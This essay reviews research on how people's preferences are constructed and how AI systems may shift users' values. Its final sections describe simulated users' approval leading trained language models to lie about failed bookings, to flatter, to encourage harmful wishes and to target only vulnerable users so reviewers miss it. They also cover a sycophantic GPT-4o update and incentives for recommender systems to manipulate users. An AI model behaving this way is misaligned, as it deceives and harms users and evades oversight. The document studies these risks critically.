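Fifty-five business students looked at six products and said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase, of one product at most. The table gives the average stated price for four of the products, with students grouped by those two digits.

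| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers offered more than three times as much for each of these four products as those with the lowest, and more than twice as much for the other two, a book and some chocolates. But the products' relative values changed little. Every group valued the keyboard at 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the trackball, and the rare wine at 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the average one. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

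Ariely and colleagues explain how answers can be both orderly and arbitrary. Suppose a student would find any price from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and any price from $10 to $50 reasonable for the rare one. The digits 25 give a price within both ranges, so she could reasonably say yes or no to either wine. She says yes to the average wine, for no strong reason, and then treats that answer as a precedent. Since the rare wine is better, she concludes that it must also be worth more than $25. If she had first said no, she would have built an equally consistent set of lower prices. An observer who saw only the finished set would think she had those preferences before she was asked.

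In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again, so they knew what they were pricing. Before they named a figure, the researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50. Over nine trials, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. The researchers report that the effect did not fade with experience and that markets did not necessarily reduce it, which is evidence against Plott's view.

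The size of the effect is uncertain. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who tried the same technique and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. The original study was also small, with only 11 students in each fifth of the sample. The correlation for the rare wine was 0.33, but with 55 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.55. A trebling of prices is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. Even if the effect is small, a person can give consistent answers without having had a settled preference before the first one.

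The students' results are partly reassuring for a system that learns only from comparisons. A model trained on their choices would have ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were. But their choices are a less reliable guide to trade-offs between different kinds of goods. An assistant that buys things for Alice has to know how much of her money a keyboard is worth, and the students' digits changed how much they would pay for one.

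### What a choice does to later preferences

In Ariely and colleagues' account, an early answer constrains later ones because people try to be consistent. Choosing something may also make them like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let each choose one of two items to keep, and then asked them to rate the goods again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who had given up a lamp she liked could reduce that discomfort by deciding she liked it less.

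Psychologists ran versions of this experiment for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that it can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true ratings are 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp, but the ratings she gives are sometimes off by a point. In the first round she rates both 5, so the experimenter, who wants a hard choice, asks her to choose between them. She takes the toaster because she likes it more, and in the second round she rates the items 6 and 4. Her ratings have moved apart as Brehm predicted, although she likes each item as much as before. Experimenters who look for tied ratings will find many pairs in which an error has hidden a real difference, and the woman's choice then shows which item she prefers.

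As a control, Chen and Risen moved the choice to the end. In the example, the woman would rate the items 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, and then choose the toaster. Her ratings would spread by the same two points, but the choice could not have caused this because she had not made it yet. Chen and Risen found spreading in this version too, so only the extra spreading in the usual order can count as an effect of choosing. Other researchers avoided the problem by having people choose between hidden options, so their choices could not reveal what they liked.

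Michal Enisman and colleagues pooled the studies with such safeguards in a 2021 meta-analysis and found that choosing still moved the ratings of chosen and rejected options apart, by a small to moderate amount. So Brehm was right that choice can change preferences, even if many of the later experiments could not have shown it. According to Kanwal and Tran, the change happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, and both dissonance and people's inferences from their own choices help explain it. A woman who is unsure how much she likes the toaster, for example, can treat having picked it as some evidence that she likes it.

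People will even draw such inferences from choices they never made. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005, people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants caught at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

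A preference between two strangers' faces is easy to give up, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick in 2012 with moral opinions. People marked how far they agreed with statements about general principles or current controversies. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that the marks expressed the opposite opinions. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for views they had just rejected.

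Accepting a reversed answer doesn't prove that anyone's opinion has changed. Participants may have skimmed the page, trusted it over their memory, or wanted to avoid an awkward conversation. What they say later is a stronger test. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of participants' responses on political issues, then asked participants to confirm them. Participants corrected about half of the altered responses. When they rated the same issues again later in the session, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the answers they thought were theirs. A second experiment replicated these findings. In it, people with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

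That difference is the most worrying result for value learning. Keswani and colleagues wanted systems to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, which is sensible when the choices are recorded correctly, but asking someone to explain a wrongly recorded choice may help make the record true. An assistant that told Alice "you've said you care more about enjoying food than about living longer", and asked her why, could move her towards that view even if it had misread her. None of these experiments used such an assistant, and a week is short compared with the years over which values develop, but they show that a single mistaken record can affect what a person sincerely says days later.

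### Training people to give better feedback

Since the form of a question affects the answer, a designer could choose the form that suits the learning method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short routes in a simple driving game. A route lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

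A person who fully accepts this scoring can still compare two routes in more than one way. Suppose the vehicle is six moves from its destination, and she sees only the next two moves of each route. On the first route, it drives two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, which scores −2 + 1 = −1 and leaves it eight moves away. On the second, it drives two moves closer and finds no coin, which scores −2 and leaves it four moves away. The first route is better by partial return, the researchers' term for the points earned so far. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the destination, the first route ends with −1 + 50 − 8 = 41 points and the second with −2 + 50 − 4 = 44. The first route therefore ends three points below the best available play. This shortfall is called regret, and it makes the second route the better one by that measure.

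Most learning methods assume that people compare partial returns. If a rater is thinking about regret, a system that makes this assumption may conclude from her answers that she dislikes coins, when she only thinks that this one was not worth the detour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people's comparisons match the assumption, whichever of the two it was:

- They displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. Each group had about 40 people, and answers moved clearly towards whichever figure was on display.
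- They taught people to calculate one of the two figures and to base their answers on it. With ten people in each group, this also had a clear effect. When people moved to a new game with different scoring, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game had tired people out.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and with nine people in each group only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant one.

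The wording of a preference question can have an effect its writers didn't intend, as happened in a follow-up study that used a game with an element of chance. The researchers wanted people to judge how good a position each route led to, so they asked which path people would prefer to start with. The clearest effect was that people judged the quality of the decisions instead.

The reward functions learned from the adjusted answers usually produced better play, as measured by the game's true scoring. The exception was training people to use partial return, which made their answers fit the assumption better but made the results worse in the original game. Making answers fit the model therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn the right thing from them.

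Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is a reasonable description of their experiments, because they had taught everyone the scoring beforehand. For the same reason, the study could not have found a change in what people wanted. The participants had no prior interest in the coins in a driving game. They were applying the scoring they had been taught, and the researchers could check their answers against it.

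Outside the laboratory, there is nothing to check people's answers against. Suppose Alice rates meals for her assistant. She might pick the burger when it asks which dinner has the better immediate outcome, and the salad when it asks which shows better decision-making. Both answers can be sincere, and giving them need not change her values. But if she spends months judging dinners by their immediate outcomes, she may start to choose them that way, much as Strandberg and colleagues' participants moved towards the views they had defended. The driving experiments were too short and too artificial to show whether this would happen.

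The method can be used without picking a single question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. A system that asks about both outcomes and decisions, and keeps the answers separate, learns more than it could from either alone. It would also learn which of Alice's preferences depend on the wording.

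### Which preferences are most open to construction?

Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with careers, homes and surgery. Complexity matters most when it forces people to trade one good thing against another. Almost everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one, because that comparison involved no sacrifice. Choosing between the P bet and the $ bet, or between lives and public money, does involve a sacrifice, and the method of asking could reverse which option people ranked higher. In the kidney study, too, people were least consistent when many features favored different options.

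People's answers can be influenced even when they know the options well. Business students know what wine and chocolate are like, but they had rarely had to say how many dollars a bottle was worth without seeing a price. Their answers were open to influence because the question was unfamiliar. Raters of AI systems are often in the same position. They have read plenty of advice, but few have had to decide whether a slightly more accurate answer is better than a slightly kinder one.

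Research on choice suggests that weakly held preferences are also more open to change, but people's own sense of how strongly they prefer something can be misleading. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to rate the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Students who chose the P bet but then priced the $ bet higher gave their choices an average rating of 3.10, close to the 3.06 given by those whose prices agreed with their choices. In the small retest of chatbot answers, by contrast, people were somewhat more likely to repeat their stronger preferences. These results are compatible because the retest asked the same question twice, while Lichtenstein and Slovic asked two different ones. Someone with a strong preference may answer a repeated question the same way every time and still give the opposite answer when it is asked in another form.

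Asking Alice to choose between a burger and a salad probably does little to change her preference, since she has made that choice hundreds of times. Asking how many years of life she would give up to eat as she pleases is more likely to influence her preference, because she has never had to put a number on it, the two goods are hard to compare, and her first answer may set a precedent for later ones. An assistant that manages her diet for years needs some answer to this second question, though it is the one she is least likely to have an answer ready for.

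## Do conversations with AI change what people value?

An assistant that asks Alice how many years of life she would give up to eat as she pleases can also offer her arguments and encouragement while she works out an answer. If her answer differs from the one she gave last month, the conversation may have changed her values, but several smaller changes would look much the same.

She may have changed only a belief, as she would if her doctor told her that her diet was harmless. She may have changed a verdict, meaning a judgement about a particular case, such as whether it was wrong to skip her last check-up. People can revise a verdict without changing their general standards. Or the conversation may have changed her priorities temporarily, so that after an hour of talk about restaurants she puts pleasure ahead of health until she gets home. Her lasting values have changed only if pleasure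 now outranks health in general, including on questions the conversation did not cover, and still does months later.

Conversations with AI can change beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with the language model GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The evidence on whether AI changes people's verdicts, priorities and lasting values is newer and harder to interpret.

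### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts and participants' answers to a later survey about social media. The survey result matters more because people may accept a suggested sentence just to save typing.

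Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. For example, someone writing about the death penalty might see suggestions that opposed it. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. PsyPost's article *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that the researchers had measured the attitudes of the 1,097 people in the second experiment weeks before the task, and that the control group's attitudes did not shift.

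Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, which suggests that an on-screen label may not solve the problem. People who see a warning learn that the suggestions lean one way, but not how far their own view has already moved, so they have no obvious way to correct for the shift.

The suggestions may have changed attitudes partly by supplying information, but attitudes shifted more when people wrote with the assistant than when they read the same suggestions as fixed text. Perhaps people persuaded themselves by writing the suggested words, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiments moved towards views they had defended. That can't be the full explanation either, because Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who did not use the suggested text.

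These experiments changed people's attitudes to a single issue. Attitudes to the death penalty combine beliefs about its effects, such as whether it deters murder, with a judgment about whether the state should execute people. Someone who values mercy and public safety equally could change her mind about the death penalty without changing how much she values either. The surveys also took place soon after the writing, so they don't measure how long the new attitudes lasted.

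### A chatbot that argues about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. Its participants were 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong, who each saw eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each scenario, they rated how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time.

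For four of the eight scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case with the participant and tried to change their rating. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by raising the person's motives or the pressure he was under. If the rating was below 5, it stressed factors such as foreseeable harm. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and barred it from revealing which way it was pushing. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

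The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who came back after two weeks and had been pushed in both directions.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed participants' moral values, and that the effect lasted and even grew. The claim of growth is weak because the second and third ratings did not differ significantly in either direction. The claim that the effect lasted has a more serious problem because of how the chatbot chose its side.

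Suppose a participant usually thinks the manager's behaviour deserves about a 6, but one day gives it an 8. The chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she gives her usual 6, and the two-point drop looks like persuasion, although she would have given a 6 anyway. This is called regression to the mean. Lower answers tend to follow unusually high ones, and higher answers tend to follow unusually low ones. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so persuasion and regression would have moved them in the same direction. The control average in the table can't show regression, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out.

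A rough calculation shows that noise alone could produce changes of about the observed size. The 47 people who returned had an average first rating of 6.06. If the chatbot had no lasting effect and ratings given two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.5, ratings would move halfway back to that average. Those that started at 7.49 would fall to about 6.78, and those that started at 3.19 would rise to about 4.63. The observed figures were 6.97 and 4.67. The match is partly luck, because the true correlation is unknown and the 26 people in the table probably had a lower average than the full group.

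The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same weakness. It divides each change by the first rating. After conversations with the persuading chatbot, any change in the intended direction counts as positive, but after control conversations, rises count as positive and falls as negative. If the persuading chatbot moves one rating from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4, both as intended, the changes score 0.125 and 0.333, an average of 0.23. The same changes after control conversations average only 0.10, because the fall counts as −0.125.

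In a supplement, Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the control ratings at 5 to compare high ratings with high and low with low. This works well for the immediate effect. Ratings changed over the five minutes only when the chatbot had argued for a change, whether toward leniency (p = 0.045) or strictness (p = 0.008).

For the two weeks that followed, though, Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the third. High control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This pattern could appear even if the persuasion had not lasted, though Teng and colleagues take it as evidence that it did. For example, if persuaded ratings went from 7.5 to 7.1 to 7.0 and matching control ratings went from 7.5 to 7.5 to 7.0, the controls would fall more in the second period, but both groups would end at the same rating. Comparing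 the first and third ratings in each group would be a better test of whether the persuasion lasted, but Teng and colleagues do not report that comparison. In the stricter direction, even the difference they did test was not significant (p = 0.120).

A better design would always choose the chatbot's side at random. The chatbot picked its side at random when the participant's first rating was exactly 5, so those cases would make a cleaner test, though probably a very small one.

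Even if the effect did last two weeks, it was an effect on verdicts about eight scenarios. Participants rated the same eight each time, so the study cannot show whether they judged any other case differently. The punishment ratings come closest to testing whether the change spread, and their results were mixed. The chatbot's overall effect on punishment was small and had disappeared two weeks later, although people it had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment by then. The researchers had also picked scenarios that people in a pilot study found only moderately immoral, and average confidence in those ratings ranged from 3.57 to 5.45 out of 9. Participants may have been forming many of these verdicts for the first time, in which case the chatbot was helping them form a judgement more than changing a settled one.

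Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind without finding it especially convincing.

### A chatbot that takes no side

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values themselves and used chatbots instructed not to persuade anyone. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas posted online, each of which set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then answered 19 questions about their own values, with different questions each time.

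Participants had no AI help with the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or recommend what to do. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the facts and considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire used a later version of Schwartz's circle of values. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into a score for personal focus:

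personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each term is a person's average rating, from 1 to 6, on the questions about one group of values, and its multiplier is the number of those questions. The score is therefore the person's average on the seven personal questions minus their average on the ten social ones.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than in the control group, 0.38 more among Claude users and 0.31 more among Gemini users. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. A 0.43-point shift is the same as rating three of the seven personal questions one point higher and leaving every other answer unchanged. Most of the change came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power.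 Their ratings for concern about others barely moved.

By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups' scores differed from the control group's by only −0.06 to 0.08 points. Between the second and third dilemmas, the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, while the control group's rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. The small differences therefore don't show that everyone returned to where they started. A small lasting effect is also possible, because with 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about 0.37 points or more.

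The cause of the temporary shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research which found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, where people give personal interests more weight. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the models' values. The people who used chatbots also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to write at least five messages. They may have shifted because they thought harder about the problem, in which case a talk with a friend might have had the same effect.

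### Why the two results can both be right

The two experiments measured different things, which could explain why one found an effect that lasted two weeks and the other found one that faded before the next task. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenarios again, so a participant who remembered an argument about the manager could repeat her new verdict two weeks later without having changed her mind about fairness in general. Rahman and colleagues changed both the dilemma and the questions, so an effect could carry over only if it was general enough to apply to a new problem. Their chatbots also didn't argue for a particular conclusion, which left participants with less to remember.

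Each experiment could have missed the kind of change that the other found. Participants might well have repeated their advice if Rahman and colleagues had returned to the job dilemma two weeks later. Teng and colleagues might have found no change in how people rated new scenarios if they had added some at the end. And if some of Teng and colleagues' two-week effect was regression to the mean, there is less of a difference between the studies to explain.

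Even a short-lived shift is a problem for value learning. If a system asks Alice what matters to her right after helping her with a decision, it may record priorities that the conversation gave her. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay.

### Moral advice in everyday use

Experiments can isolate the effect of a conversation, but they give little evidence of how often people rely on AI for moral judgements in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

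The study defines a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job who starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she really cares about. This is very close to the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured. Whether that shift counts as distortion depends on what the person valued beforehand, which a transcript seldom shows.

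Sharma and colleagues therefore measured something easier to observe, which they call value judgement distortion potential. A conversation has this potential when the user hands moral judgements to the AI, because the AI's values could then replace the user's own. The potential is moderate if, for example, the user regularly asks the AI whether she is a good person, and severe if she systematically leaves moral questions to the AI and trusts only its guidance.

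One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. According to Anthropic, the potential was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in 1 in 210 and mild in 1 in 70. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked Claude to judge someone in their lives or their own behaviour. Claude might call a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and say that the user should leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back.

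The severe rate is less certain than it looks. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but there were only four levels, so a one-level error can matter. Moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones. If the model wrongly rated 5% of moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe category. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

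The rates also cannot show that Claude changed anyone's values. People often ask whether a partner is manipulative because they already suspect it, and some would have left the relationship without asking Claude. Measuring Claude's effect would require knowing what these people valued before and what similar people decided without the conversation. The study has neither kind of information because it looked at each conversation separately. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis cannot directly confirm harm, and calls for interviews, studies that cover several conversations, and randomised trials.

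Sharma and colleagues searched for cases in which distortion had actually happened and found no distorted value judgements in the December sample. We can learn very little from this, because the search relied on signs such as users expressing regret in the same conversation. That method can detect changes that people later reject, but it would miss lasting ones, since a person who had fully adopted new values would have nothing to regret.

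The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their value judgements. They gave one less often than average when there were signs that a judgement had actually been distorted, but this is partly a result of the method, since regret was one of the signs. The higher ratings are harder to attribute to the method, although people who choose to rate conversations may not be typical users.

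### The evidence for lasting change

The experiments are good evidence that AI can change people's verdicts and attitudes within minutes, and that even a chatbot with no side to argue can briefly change which values people put first. They do not establish that AI conversations change lasting values. To show that, a study would have to find a change in people's general standards that appears on new questions and is still present months later. Rahman and colleagues tested new questions, but only within a single session. Teng and colleagues followed up after two weeks, but used the same questions as before.

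Some evidence suggests that lasting change is possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, in which a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen benevolence still had a detectable effect four weeks later. But the exercise was designed to change a particular value, so the result is a better guide to what a deliberately persuasive chatbot might do than to the effect of ordinary advice.

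If ordinary conversations have a lasting effect, it may be small, and detecting it would take a much larger experiment. As a rule of thumb, comparing two groups requires about 16/d² people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 per group. Measuring everyone's values at the start would reduce this to about 800 if the first and last scores correlate at 0.7, as in the studies of young adults' values. An effect of 0.1 would hardly matter after one conversation, but it could matter a great deal if hundreds of conversations pushed the same way and the effects added up. It is unknown whether they would, since people may get used to an assistant's advice and discount it.

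A temporary shift could also change lasting values indirectly. If a ten-minute conversation makes career success seem more important just as someone is deciding whether to move for a job, the feeling may fade by evening, but she may already have accepted the job. Years in a more competitive workplace, away from her old friends, could then change her values, as jobs and turning points ordinarily do. A questionnaire given an hour after the conversation would miss this change, and years later it would be very hard to trace it back to the chatbot.

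## What does the feedback loop do to the values being learned?

The experiments on conversations with AI looked only at how the chatbot influenced the person. But developers also train chatbots on people's reactions, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose Alice's assistant has made her slightly more relaxed about her diet. She now rates its answers with that more relaxed attitude, the next version of the assistant learns from her ratings, and then that version talks to her too.

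This loop can change Alice's values in two ways. Her ratings may reward the assistant for influencing her, for example if she rates it higher for soothing her than for reminding her about vegetables. Her values can also drift without such a reward, if the assistant keeps making the same small mistake about what she wants and she keeps adjusting to it. Removing the reward for influence would stop the first process but could leave the second running.

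### When influence earns reward

Carroll and colleagues describe the first process by extending the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In that model, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A single reward function scores what happens, and the system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest total score.

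Carroll and colleagues add an evaluative state, which includes everything about a person that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each evaluative state has its own reward function. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world, so the system's actions can change how she will score its later actions. In Alice's case, the state of the world might include her blood pressure and what is in her fridge, while her evaluative state is either worried or relaxed. She scores a burger badly when she is worried and well when she is relaxed, and soothing her makes the relaxed state more likely.

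Carroll and colleagues judge whether the assistant influenced Alice by comparing her with an inaction baseline, which is how her evaluative state would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. The baseline can include change, since people's values also develop without AI. If Alice would have a 30% chance of relaxing about her diet by June without the assistant, and the assistant raises it to 70%, it influences her. If the chance is 30% either way, it doesn't, even if she does relax.

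Under their definition, an influence incentive exists when every highest-scoring policy changes how the person develops relative to this baseline. The system doesn't have to plan the change or represent the person's values. A system rewarded only for acting at random would qualify if its actions changed people. The definition also covers good influence, such as a tutor's, so an influence incentive isn't necessarily objectionable.

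The baseline can be hard to define. A news recommender has to show something, so it has no obvious way of doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice for such a system is somewhat arbitrary. For Alice, inaction could mean having no assistant, or having one that places her orders without comment. If the silent assistant would make her eat worse than having none, the estimate of how much an assistant that comments influences her would depend on which baseline is used.

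### Why influencing Bob pays

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy material, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural scepticism. Bob is a sceptic the first time he sees the material, so he scores it at −100. If the system keeps showing it, he scores it at 100 each time after that, because he is now a believer.

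| Steps | Total from influencing Bob every time | Total from doing nothing, at 0 a step | Total from doing nothing, at 10 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

If inaction scores 0, influence does as well as inaction at the second step and better from the third. The last column uses the score that Carroll and colleagues give to inaction in an example with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. With that score, influence still starts to do better than inaction at the third step. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her but would not want the system to convert Bob, although the numbers are the same.

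Making Bob's first objection stronger only delays the switch. If he scored his first exposure at −10,000, influence would overtake inaction, which earns 10 points a step, on the 113th step. At one step a day, that takes less than four months.

One might reply that Bob's first score should allow for how long he will be a believer. If he dreads being one, he should object more strongly the longer the system will run, so that influencing him would never give the higher total score. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believing Bob could then raise his own scores until it did, the sceptical Bob could respond, and so on without end. The reply also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is disputed in philosophy and economics. A system that maximises thumbs-up ratings over time has this assumption built in, because it counts a believer's rating and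 a sceptic's rating equally.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two evaluative states, no randomness and an irreversible change. Suppose that, in the long run, the changed person would give a higher average score per step than the original person would under any policy that left her alone. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every best policy involves changing her. As in the table, a one-time loss cannot outweigh an advantage that keeps accumulating. The result does not strictly cover Bob, because he becomes a sceptic again when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is the same as long as the system keeps showing him the material.

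### Short horizons do not remove the incentive

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. Since long horizons can make influence worthwhile, a developer might train the system to optimize only for the person's immediate reaction. A system with a one-step horizon would not convert Bob, because doing so loses 100 points now and the benefits come later.

This doesn't always work, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news but leaves the reader disillusioned, so later recommendations score lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article scores 2, clickbait scores 3, and everything scores 0 once the reader is disillusioned. With a horizon of one step, the system shows clickbait. With a horizon of ten steps, it does far better by starting with articles, since ten articles score 20 in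 total and opening with clickbait scores 3.

Even then, the best policy is to show nine articles and finish with clickbait, for 21 points, because the harm comes after the system has stopped counting. Carroll and colleagues' own version also has clickbait as the best final action. (What changes here is the reader's trust more than her values, but their model treats both as changes in her evaluative state.)

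YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system find other kinds of influence that take many steps to raise its reward, such as getting people into the habit of checking the site. Some influence is worthwhile only at horizons in between. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would therefore have to know what kinds of influence were possible and how long each takes to raise the reward, which is hard to know in advance.

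### Training on users' approval

These examples prove that influence can score best, but a real training process might never find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

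- In conversations resembling therapy, the trained model encouraged users to act on harmful wishes they had expressed.
- When a booking failed and the user could not see the error, the model claimed that it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, the model agreed with their views, however extreme.

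The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour with high ratings. Most people seeking help would probably not do that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to identify them from their background information, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. This policy earns the most reward because encouraging harm would lose approval from the other 98%. It is also hard to notice, since a reviewer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a user from the 2% (0.98 to the power of 50).

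Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added standard safety examples to the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They then had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

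The experiment is better evidence about approval than about values. In the therapy and political settings, users already had the wishes and opinions that the model encouraged, and in the booking setting the model mostly gave them a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to changing what someone wants, but Williams and colleagues describe its simulated feedback as unrealistic. Users were not followed long enough in any setting to show whether their standards changed. In the therapy setting, the users' descriptions also made the susceptible ones fairly easy to recognise, although the researchers report that the model targeted them even without being told outright that they were gullible.

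A related problem later appeared in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

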